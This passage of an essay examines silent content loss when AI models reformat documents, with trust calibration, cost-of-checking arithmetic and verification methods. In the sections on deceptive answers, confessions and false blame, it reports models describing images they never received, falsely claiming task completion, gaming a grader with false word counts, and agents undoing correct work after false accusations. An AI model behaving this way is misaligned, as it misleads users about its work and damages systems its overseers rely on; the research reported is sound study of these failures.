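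Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for someone checking the example report, since it lacks only one of its 240 items. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because one wrong guess lowers precision more when there is only one line to find. Putting the instructions after the two texts also lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 78.8 to 66.1, though it made almost no difference on code. An employee who asks about omissions after receiving the new report is using that same order.

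Reasoning raised the scores of the two models tested with and without it by 7.9%, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. The researchers suspect that models find the gaps by reconstructing the original as they reason. If so, checking for omissions involves copying a long text, which carries the same risk of skipping something.

Newer models do much better on part of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI tests easier to repeat, reran most of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On code changes, using a different set of prompts nearly doubled its score, from 23.4 to 44.7. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, gives results for 14 models, and the top two are the same as in the 2025 paper. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which may have solved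 the whole test.

Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score on their test would not show that a model can do a harder task, because the test removes complete lines and leaves the others unchanged. In a summary or a rewritten note, every sentence may differ from the source. With the paired clinical notes of Fox and colleagues, eight kinds of model judge picked out the damaged note in 79% to 94% of cases when text had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (guessing gives 50%). The judges could not reason before answering, and notes with a single omission are harder to judge than notes with many. In both studies, the models examined damage that researchers had introduced deliberately, so neither shows whether a model is better or worse at finding its own omissions.

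### Files that never arrived

A model can compare its output only with the text it received. If an extractor dropped a footnote from a Word file, the footnote is missing from both the input and the output, so even a flawless comparison won't reveal the loss.

The extreme case is a file that never reaches the model. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from questions about charts in scientific papers. It classified 87% of the answers from its model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from the newer gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI calls any answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a chart the model never received, so the label doesn't necessarily imply a plan to mislead.

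Two related tests measured false accounts of the model's own work:

| Deceptive answers | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some of those tasks had disabled tools or missing content, much like the tests, so the model may improve less in situations it hasn't practised. In a large sample meant to represent real ChatGPT use, a program that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. The flagged cases ranged from fairly minor to more worrying.

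Results for 2026 are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card continues these tests and adds two more, one for requesting unnecessary confirmations and one for using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces that model as one that checks its work, but this describes the intended behaviour and doesn't measure how many errors the checks find. Hetzscholdt's essay *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, whose text Claude wrote, mentions an outside test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. That figure is second-hand and can't be compared with the 17% above because the tasks differed, but it is a reason not to assume that the problem disappeared after GPT-5.

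A missing image is also easy to notice, because the question refers to a chart and the context window contains none. A missing part of a document is much less obvious. In Li's test, the models that found no maximum pressure in a manual correctly described the text they had received, but nothing in that text showed that a footer was missing. A model that rarely gives false answers about missing images may therefore still not notice that it has received only six chapters of a seven-chapter report.

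### Training a model to admit failures

Developers can train a model to report on its own answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers and then, on request, produces a separate report called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

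Ordinary training rewards an answer for several qualities at once, so an answer that looks right can earn more than one that admits a problem. OpenAI therefore scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated kept any reward it gained by cheating and earned more for reporting that it had cheated.

In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the real counts didn't always match. A weak grader often accepted the labels anyway. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement. As training with the weak grader continued, the grader wrongly accepted the main answers more often, while the confessions became more accurate.

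Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why the same grader might encourage a model to cheat on a task but confess honestly afterwards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the grader can easily confirm it. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial that fools the grader half the time.

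In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported was higher. For example, if a model broke an instruction in 400 of 1,000 answers and failed to confess in 44 of them, it would have concealed or missed 11% of its violations.

For document work, the kind of failure matters more than the average. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not registered a mistake. A confession should therefore work best when the loss resulted from something like a decision. If a model shortened the last chapter to stay within its output limit, its list of instructions would include "change nothing else", and the shortening would be easy to report. But if the model dropped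 the payment condition while copying and didn't register the mistake, it would not be able to report the loss.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, makes a related objection in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*. An admission is easy to verify because it points to the problem, but verifying a confession that everything is fine takes as much work as verifying the original answer. This objection is hard to dismiss for preservation tasks, where "nothing is missing" is both the normal answer and the one the employee most needs to trust.

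The method is also at an early stage, and OpenAI calls its small-scale training a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to report a failed instruction and less likely to express only uncertainty. It did worse in a test of deliberately poor performance, where it often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

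### When the model accepts blame for nothing

An employee who distrusts the closing message might write, "You left something out. Fix it." If nothing is missing from the report, this instruction can itself cause content to be lost.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to false accusations. In each of its 365 tasks, someone blamed an agent for a problem after the agent's work had reached a verified correct state. Records in the agent's files supported the existing work, but the facts that would have disproved the accusation were in systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers then replayed a fixed set of events to check whether anything had stopped working.

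These are the results for six of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code:

| Model | Accepted blame at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Several models damaged work more often than they accepted blame. In one case, a manager blamed a security certificate setting for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate was available and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check. When the stronger models did damage, they had often cited the evidence for leaving the work alone before acting against it. The weaker models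 mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change.

Agents used evidence to defend their work less often when they had completed and verified it in the same session than when the work was older and had saved records. The share of runs in which they did so was about 7 percentage points lower.

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 a written rule not to undo verified work without new evidence that the models could check in their files. Averaged over four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. A program that blocked irreversible actions when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession reduced it to 10.8%.

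The study deliberately gave the agent no way to check whether the accusation was true, whereas a model with both versions of a report in its context window can look for the supposed gap. The study also included no justified accusations, so it can't show whether the models that resisted false blame would have accepted true blame. A model that rejects every complaint would do very well on this test but would be no use to someone who had found a real omission.

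The results still affect how to phrase the question. "What did you leave out?" presupposes an omission, and a model might answer by naming a harmless change or inventing a missing clause. If it then regenerates the report to fix the supposed gap, it puts all 240 items at risk again. At the illustrative loss rate of 0.1% per item, regenerating the report has about a 21% chance of losing or changing at least one. It is safer to ask the model to quote the supposedly missing passage from the original and to make no changes until the employee has looked at it.

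### When a self-report is evidence

How much an answer should change the employee's mind depends on how much more often the model gives it when the report is damaged than when it is intact. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of damage after the answer = odds before × P(answer if damaged) / P(answer if intact).

If a model ends every job with "The content is unchanged", the message is equally likely whether or not content was lost, so it is not evidence either way.

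The clinical notes supply some realistic values. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested answered yes or no about whether a note was both accurate and complete. It objected to 40.3% of the notes with an omission and 31.8% of the complete ones. A different prompt, which told a model with time to reason to list the transcript's facts and check each of them, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Suppose that these rates applied to reports and that 20% of the reports were damaged before anyone asked:

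| Illustrative chance that the report is damaged | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed closing message | – | 20% |
| Yes-or-no question | 24% | 18% |
| Facts listed and checked | 60% | 14% |

With the better prompt, a warning triples the chance that something is wrong, but no warning lowers it only from 20% to 14%. The model still missed almost two-thirds of the damaged notes, so most damaged reports would pass without a warning. A newer model might do better, but it would have to catch nearly all omissions for the absence of a warning to be strong evidence that nothing is missing.

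A model's warning about missing content is more useful when it is specific about the location, because the reader can then check it without relying on the model's honesty. If the warning is "The condition in the payment clause is missing", the reader can confirm it in the original in seconds. An admission that the model shortened chapter 7 or couldn't open an attachment is useful for the same reason.

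A model's statement about what it did needs support from outside its own text. If the harness recorded a program that compared the two files, and the program's output, the employee can rely on that record as far as the program's method allows. Without such a record, "I checked every clause" is about as informative as the fixed closing message. A confidence figure becomes useful once a company has checked enough reports to know whether those rated 95% were intact more often than those rated 70%.

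## What it means to trust a system the right amount

The employee has a tidy new report, a closing message that is no evidence of whether content was lost, and a deadline. An employee who sends the report without comparing it with the old one is relying on the system. Trust often leads to reliance, but either can occur without the other.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends not only on trust but also on workload, time and confidence in one's own ability. An employee may doubt the new report but send it anyway because it is due in ten minutes, or trust it but still check it because the company requires that.

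People can rely on a system too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand, so it can be high or low. Someone who expects a bad system to fail is as well calibrated as someone who expects a good one to succeed. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in what a system can do. Suppose a company processes equal numbers of three kinds of document, and two employees estimate how often the model damages each:

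| Damaged documents (illustrative) | Actual rate | Ann's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 2% | 14% | 5% |
| Reports with tables | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Contracts with footnotes | 33% | 16% | 40% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Ann's estimates are exactly right on average, but they hardly help her decide what to check. Ben is too pessimistic about everything, but he will still check the contracts first.

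People can also trust a system the right amount for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people always trust a system to meet a specific expectation, which they call a contract. For the example report, the contract is that all 240 items survive. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's ability to fulfil that contract. A researcher can test this by measuring people's trust before and after making the system better or worse.

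An employee who trusts the model because its reports have straight table borders would keep trusting it even if it began dropping a clause from every report, because the borders would still be straight. That trust is unwarranted even when the report is intact.

### Task, document and consequence

No single level of trust fits a system whose performance varies widely from task to task, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who trusted his word processor with simple documents but expected it to crash on documents that were long or had many large images. After each software upgrade, he became wary of many functions again.

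The same model may keep Python code intact but damage a ledger, so trust should depend on the task and the type of document. It should also depend on the consequences of an error. Losing a payment condition does more harm in a signed contract than in an internal draft, even if it is equally likely in both.

People are not very good at judging an AI's reliability separately for each task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 US adults worked with one simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI gave correct answers 30% of the time when looking for grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants used either the AI's answer or their own, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the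 AI would be right next time.

Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. The researchers count any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict, since people might reasonably expect a system that does well at one task to do well at another. But participants also corrected their estimates too slowly, moving them only about half as far after each answer as probability theory prescribes. They chose the AI's answer more often when they believed the AI was accurate, so mistaken beliefs affected their choices.

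*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same three researchers, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved almost as far as the theory prescribes. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number, so an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing.

An older experiment supports this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that those abilities weren't.

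### How researchers judge reliance

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people rely on AI appropriately if they use its advice when it is good and not when it is bad. Researchers still disagree about how to score this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, describes three main approaches. If a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, the switch counts as "appropriate reliance" under one approach, "correct AI reliance" under another and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

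Scoring by outcome has a drawback for document work, because the employee has to decide whether to check the report before knowing if anything is missing. Skipping the check can be sensible even if the report later turns out to be damaged.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It measures two losses separately. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to tell good cases from bad ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are damaged, and a company has time to check 200 with checks that catch everything. It would find about 40 of the damaged reports if it picked at random and all 200 if it picked perfectly. It relies on the AI for the other 800 reports either way, so the whole difference comes from which reports it checks.

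### When a check is worth its cost

A rational decision-maker needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the report has a loss that matters, L the cost of that loss, d the chance that a check catches it, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected cost is

p × L.

With a check, the company pays for the check and still bears the losses that the check misses:

c + p × (1 − d) × L.

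The check is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose 40 of the example report's 240 items could do real harm if lost. At the illustrative loss rate of 0.1% per item, the chance of losing at least one of them is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. A side-by-side comparison takes an hour and a half, which costs €60 at €40 an hour. Optimistically, it catches half the losses.

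| Illustrative | Internal report | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a loss that matters (L) | €200 | €50,000 |
| Expected saving from the check (p × d × L) | €4 | €1,000 |
| Cost of the check (c) | €60 | €60 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The check is worth doing if a loss would cost more than €3,000. If the employee compares only the 40 important items, which takes a sixth of the time with the same success rate, the threshold falls to €500. When several checks are available, the best one has the largest p × d × L − c.

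Checking the contract still leaves an expected loss of €1,000, because half of the errors get through. A second reader who caught half of the remaining errors would cut that loss by €500 at a cost of €60, but may overlook the same things as the first. Reducing p, the probability of an error, might achieve more than either check. One way to do this is to have the model patch the file instead of regenerating it.

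The rule assumes that correcting an error costs nothing and that the check raises no false alarms. It also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a small loss that is certain to happen. If a single bad contract could bankrupt a company, that company should check more than the rule requires.

### When nobody knows the loss rate

The employee can estimate c and L, but p is usually unknown. Rearranging the rule gives the value of p above which a check is worthwhile:

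p = c / (d × L).

This is 0.24% for the contract and 60% for the internal report. The employee doesn't need a precise estimate in either case. It would be rash to assume that a model damages fewer than one contract in 400, and a model that seriously damaged most of its reports would probably not still be in use.

An estimate matters when the threshold is close to plausible values of p. If a loss would cost €3,000, the threshold is 4%. The company can then check a sample of reports thoroughly and combine the results with its initial guess. Biswas and colleagues use a standard formula of this kind as their benchmark. Applied to damaged reports, it is

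estimate = (S × p₀ + f) / (S + n),

where p₀ is the initial guess, S is the number of reports that the guess should count for, n is the number of reports checked and f is the number found damaged. Suppose the company starts with a guess of 10% that counts for ten reports, then finds one damaged report in 50. The estimate falls to 2/60, or 3.3%, which is below the threshold. But if the checks catch only half of the damaged reports, there were probably two. The estimate is then 5%, and checking is worthwhile after all.

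A run of intact reports is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If p is the true damage rate, the chance of n intact reports in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% risk of being wrong, one can conclude from twenty intact reports only that the damage rate is below about 14%. By the same standard, the company would need about 1,250 intact reports in a row to conclude that the rate is below the contract's threshold of 0.24%. Few users will ever have a long enough record to justify skipping that check.

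The sample also has to resemble the documents the system will process. Jacovi and colleagues make this a condition for trusting any evaluation, so a hundred letters that came through intact are weak evidence that contracts will too. Changing the model or the harness also requires a new sample.

Other ways of estimating p are worse. The forum posts that Mittal and colleagues collected show that a failure can happen, but not how often users experience it. Models also judge their own chances of success poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and every model tested was overconfident. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer models are better calibrated.

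### How people judge what a model can do

Most users keep no records and infer p from the few results they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make this inference. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 sets of tasks, including maths, law and moral reasoning.

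For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they could be badly wrong. In one case, people saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to simulate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real models. They varied how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. If α is that ratio, a person should use the model only when they believe its chance of success is at least

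α / (1 + α).

The threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. As in the checking rule, how sure one has to be depends on how bad an error would be. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold, it came last with 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca 7B, which scored 0.392.

The gap at 99% is small, the results come from a simulation, and all eight models are long out of date, but the logic behind the result doesn't depend on any of this. A model that can answer every question a weaker model can, and more, can still do worse in use if its successes lead people to ask it questions it can't answer.

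One explanation, from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), is that people assume whatever is hard for them is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

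Reformatting is easy for people, so someone who judges an AI system by what people find easy will probably underestimate the chance that it makes a mistake when reformatting. After seeing one silly mistake, the same person may overestimate that chance.

The way a model presents its answers can add to the error. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' answers to difficult questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. Correct answers were rated higher than incorrect ones 75% to 78% of the time using the models' probabilities, and 59% to 60% of the time using the estimates of people who read the standard explanations, where guessing would give 50%.

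Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were better at this when the wording matched the model's internal probability, for example when an unlikely answer began with "I am not sure". However, this did not improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct a wrong answer, whereas the employee can consult the old report.

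### The cost of distrust

Checking can also cost more than it saves. If the company checked 1,000 internal reports like the one in the example, it would spend €60,000 to avoid €4,000 in expected losses.

Refusing to use the system at all can also be expensive. Suppose a colleague can reformat a report in Word for €80, leaving the text in place, with a 0.5% chance of a loss that matters. These are the expected totals, ignoring the price of the AI:

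| Illustrative expected cost | Internal report | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a check | €8 | €2,000 |
| AI with the €60 check | €64 | €1,060 |
| Colleague | €81 | €330 |

The company should give the contract to the colleague and the internal report to the AI. Refusing to use the AI for internal reports because it might ruin a contract wastes €73 per report. The comparison also depends on how well people do the job. If the colleague damaged 5% of contracts, the expected cost of doing the work by hand would be €2,580, and the AI with a check would be the better choice. This is plausible for work such as clinical notes, where Asgari and colleagues found more omissions in the clinicians' versions than in GPT-4's.

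Dreyfuss and Raux observed harmful distrust in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents that usually gives useful answers. They showed 905 current or expectant parents examples of its mistakes. All the examples were equally useless, but one group saw mistakes that a person might have made and the other saw stranger ones. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, and advice on baby food is a strange one.

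Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot. Strange mistakes therefore put people off a good system, although they were no more harmful than understandable ones.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people react too little to feedback. The kind of error may explain the difference, since a plain "incorrect" after a grammar question is much less striking than advice about baby food. A model's silent omissions are even less striking, so they may do little to reduce trust, even though it ought to fall.

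Jacovi and colleagues point out that warranted distrust makes an imperfect system usable, because people can avoid the tasks it does badly and use it for the rest.

### Whether "trust" is the right word for a tool

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust here. Jacovi and colleagues cite Annette Baier, who uses "reliance" for inanimate objects such as a stool. We may feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but not when a stool collapses, because the stool had no intentions towards us. On this view, we rely on a language model as we rely on a stool, and talk of trusting it wrongly suggests that it has goodwill.

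The objection is right about the decision itself. The checking rule uses two probabilities and two costs, none of which depends on the model's intentions. An employee can ask how often the system damages contracts and what that would cost the company without using the word "trust".

The word "trust" is still useful for describing people's attitudes. Jacovi and colleagues keep it because users do attribute intentions to AI systems, even though the systems are tools. Lee and See found that people respond socially to technology and that their trust influences whether they rely on it. A theory that left out trust could not easily explain why the parents turned away from Dewey.

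There is some evidence that treating a model as a person leads to worse decisions. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned maths problems to either a human or an AI. The human solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard ones. For half of the participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a neutral "black box".

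After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants with the humanlike version gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box. In the humanlike group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. The groups were small, and because the two versions differed in several ways, the experiment can't show which feature mattered.

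## Checks that find missing or altered content

Even a worthwhile check can miss many errors, so it makes sense to reduce the chance of errors too. The employee should first save a copy of the original where no agent can change it, because every later comparison and repair depends on that copy. The employee should then decide how much of the text the model has to write.

### Editing less of the document

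When only the style needs to change, the safest method is a script that restyles a copy of the file and leaves the sentences as they are. A faulty script can still do damage, but it tends to cause the same error in every report, so the company can fix the script once and reuse it.

A patch edit changes only the words that need to change and leaves the rest alone. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, compared 482 short documents and programs with correctly edited versions. Copying whole lines from the originals would have supplied 74% to 98% of the tokens in the edited versions, depending on the collection. A model that regenerates the full text could alter any of those tokens, and regenerating them has no benefit.

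A patch has to identify the right place to edit, and each way to do that can fail. Quoting the old text fails if the same words occur twice, as "within 30 days" does in a contract with two payment clauses. For this reason, search-and-replace instructions reproduced only 81% to 94% of Liu's correct edits. Line numbers are unambiguous, but when Liu shifted them at random by up to one line, only 15% of the edits were still exactly right. GitHub's code-editing model gives both the number and the text of a line to be deleted, so software can check one against the other (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026).

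The best edit format depends on the model. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the programmer Can Bölük had 16 models undo small bugs in JavaScript files using three formats: a diff, search and replace, and one that gave each line a short code the model could refer to. Changing only the format raised the success rate of one model, Grok Code Fast 1, from 6.7% to 68.3%. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that search and replace generally did better than standard diffs. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) also found standard diffs less accurate, but warned that search and replace can break if the document contains the symbols that mark the start and end of an edit.

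These tests mostly used code and measured whether the requested change succeeded. For silent loss, the more important difference is that a failed patch usually produces an error message, while a faulty regeneration still produces a document, so the error is easier to miss.

A successful edit can still damage the rest of the file. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to reformat a single object, such as a table or a header, in real Word documents. Everything else the researchers checked was intact in 91% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but in only 56% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The damage included changed text and formatting that had spread to other objects. Some agents unpacked the Word file, edited its XML and repacked it, which can produce a file that Word rejects or opens without some of the changes. An agent that works through Word's own programming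 interface avoids that particular risk.

### Splitting and locking

Splitting a long report into chapters may help, because GPT-5.4 kept much more of short documents than of long ones over 20 edits. That experiment didn't test splitting, though, and splitting helps only if the loss rate per item rises with length, since at a fixed rate ten chapters lose as many items as one report. Splitting also makes it harder to keep references between chapters consistent, which *LEDGER* (2026), a test of document editing with 1,900 cases, treats as one of the main difficulties. The employee should therefore split the report at chapter boundaries, have software join the parts, and check the cross-references afterwards.

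Software can also keep some content away from the model. Before the edit, it replaces the payment clause with a marker such as CLAUSE-017, and afterwards it restores the original clause. The model may lose or repeat the marker, but a simple search will show that. This doesn't work if the clause needs translating or proofreading, and the model can't take the clause into account when it edits the rest of the document.

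Another kind of lock rejects edits that fail a test. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that lets a model replace up to 40 consecutive lines of a scientific paper. The program accepts an edit only if the paper still builds without errors and every citation and experimental number is on an approved list. In 192 trials with qwen3.7-plus, it accepted 75% of the edits. None of the accepted edits contained an invented citation or an unapproved result, but 5.6% of them had lost or changed an unrelated sentence about a system with 12 layers.

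Such a test looks for things that shouldn't be there, so it doesn't catch the deletion of an approved number. To catch omissions, a test has to check that everything on the list is still in the document. Yang's program also rewrites the whole section if it can't use the model's patch, which brings back the risk that patching is supposed to avoid. Anyone who uses such a tool should find out whether it has such a fallback and whether it records each use.

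### Comparing the files with software

Suppose the new report has four errors. The payment condition is gone, "30 days" has become "80 days" in another clause, two prices in a table have changed places, and one row of another table is missing. These are the errors that four simple checks would find:

| Check | Lost condition | "80 days" | Swapped prices | Lost row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text line by line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
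| Counting headings, rows and notes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Matching numbers, names and dates | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Looking up each item on a list from the source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A line-by-line comparison is the best first check if the wording should be identical. The employee extracts the plain text of both versions, which removes differences in font and layout, and a program marks every remaining difference. The lost condition appears as seven deleted words. If the request was only for a new style, even one unexplained difference is a reason to look closer.

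This comparison can't find text that the extractor drops from both files, so someone should confirm that the extracted original contains the footnotes and text boxes. It also doesn't show structural losses, such as a broken link.

The opposite problem is too many differences. Park and colleagues had three people judge 258 Word files that agents had edited. By majority, the people accepted 167 and rejected 91. The researchers then compared these verdicts with those of automatic checkers:

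| Checker | Wrong files accepted | Correct files rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Word's own comparison | 2 of 91 | 100 of 167 |
| Page images at least 99% similar | 41 of 91 | 27 of 167 |
| Page images at least 99.9% similar | 7 of 91 | 46 of 167 |
| Properties of Word objects | 5 of 91 | 28 of 167 |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 11 of 91 | 20 of 167 |

Word's comparison flagged almost every faulty file, but it also flagged most of the correct ones. For example, it reported every edited SmartArt diagram as one deletion and one insertion, whether or not the edit was right. Every checker except GPT-6 Astra also had a correct version to compare with, which the employee doesn't have. The files tested whether agents had carried out commands in Word, so the figures don't show how often each method would find a lost clause.

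Comparing page images is a weak way to find missing or altered content. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 images of documents before and after a formatting change and a checklist of 81 properties, it found only 35% of the changed properties. It often missed differences in fonts and line spacing. A missing paragraph would probably be easier to see, but a changed digit might not be.

If an edit was supposed to change many sentences, someone has to decide which differences to read first. *TalkLess* (Benharrak, Peng and Pavel, 2025) describes an editor for shortening recorded speech that sorts changes by risk, from removing "um" at the bottom to removing information at the top. Twelve people who tried it found the work less demanding than with an older tool, though that doesn't show they overlooked fewer losses. If the automatic sorting wrongly labels the payment condition a repetition, the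 reviewer may skip it.

### Counting, matching and listing

The easiest check is to have a program count the headings, paragraphs, tables, rows, footnotes, links and formulas in both files, chapter by chapter. Chapter totals matter because a paragraph lost from chapter 2 and an extra one in chapter 6 cancel out in the total for the whole document. Counting reveals truncated documents and lost tables immediately, but it doesn't detect altered content.

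A program can check more closely by extracting every number, name and date from both versions and comparing how often each one occurs. Checking only that "30" appears would miss a loss if the number occurs six times in the original and five in the new version. The program also needs to treat "12 May" and "12/05" as the same date if the house style changes how dates look. It will miss swapped prices, because both numbers are still present, unless it also compares the words or table headings next to them.

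The lost payment condition contains no number, name or date, so a check that matches only those misses it. If the check also counted words that limit a statement, such as "if", "unless", "except", "only" and "not", it would show that the new report has one fewer "if". This is crude, but it takes almost no effort and covers some of the words whose loss does the most harm.

A list of items made from the source before the edit covers whatever the list's author considers important. In a preservation task, each entry should be an exact quotation with its location. Software can then search the new report for each quotation, and a person needs to look only at the ones it can't find. The 240 searches take seconds, and the company can reuse the list for the next version. Making the list takes the most work, and anything left off it goes unchecked. If the wording was allowed to change, a person or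 a model has to judge whether each item is still there.

### Converting the document back

The round trip that Laban and colleagues used to test models can also check a single reversible edit, such as a translation or a change of file format. The employee asks a new session of the model, which has no access to the original, to convert the result back, then compares the output with the original. If the first conversion dropped the payment condition, the model can restore it only by guessing.

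False alarms limit its use as an everyday check. Suppose the model damages 20% of reports when converting them and 20% when converting them back, and that the comparison always reveals damage from the first conversion. Of 1,000 reports, the check correctly flags the 200 damaged in the first conversion, but it also flags 160 of the 800 intact ones because converting them back damaged them. Only 56% of the alarms are correct. A good result is more informative, although it can also occur because the model left the document unchanged. The employee should delete the converted-back copy afterwards, since it is useful only for the comparison.

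### Linking a summary to its source

Most of these checks work only when the new version resembles the old one, and a summary doesn't. A summary can instead link each statement to the passage it came from. The leaflet discussed earlier tells patients to keep taking their tablets unless they develop a rash. If a summary leaves out the exception, its link is still correct, and a reader who opens it can see what is missing. For this to work, the link should show the whole sentence and the ones around it, not just the matching words. Because models sometimes splice quotations together, a program should also check that each quoted passage appears in the source.

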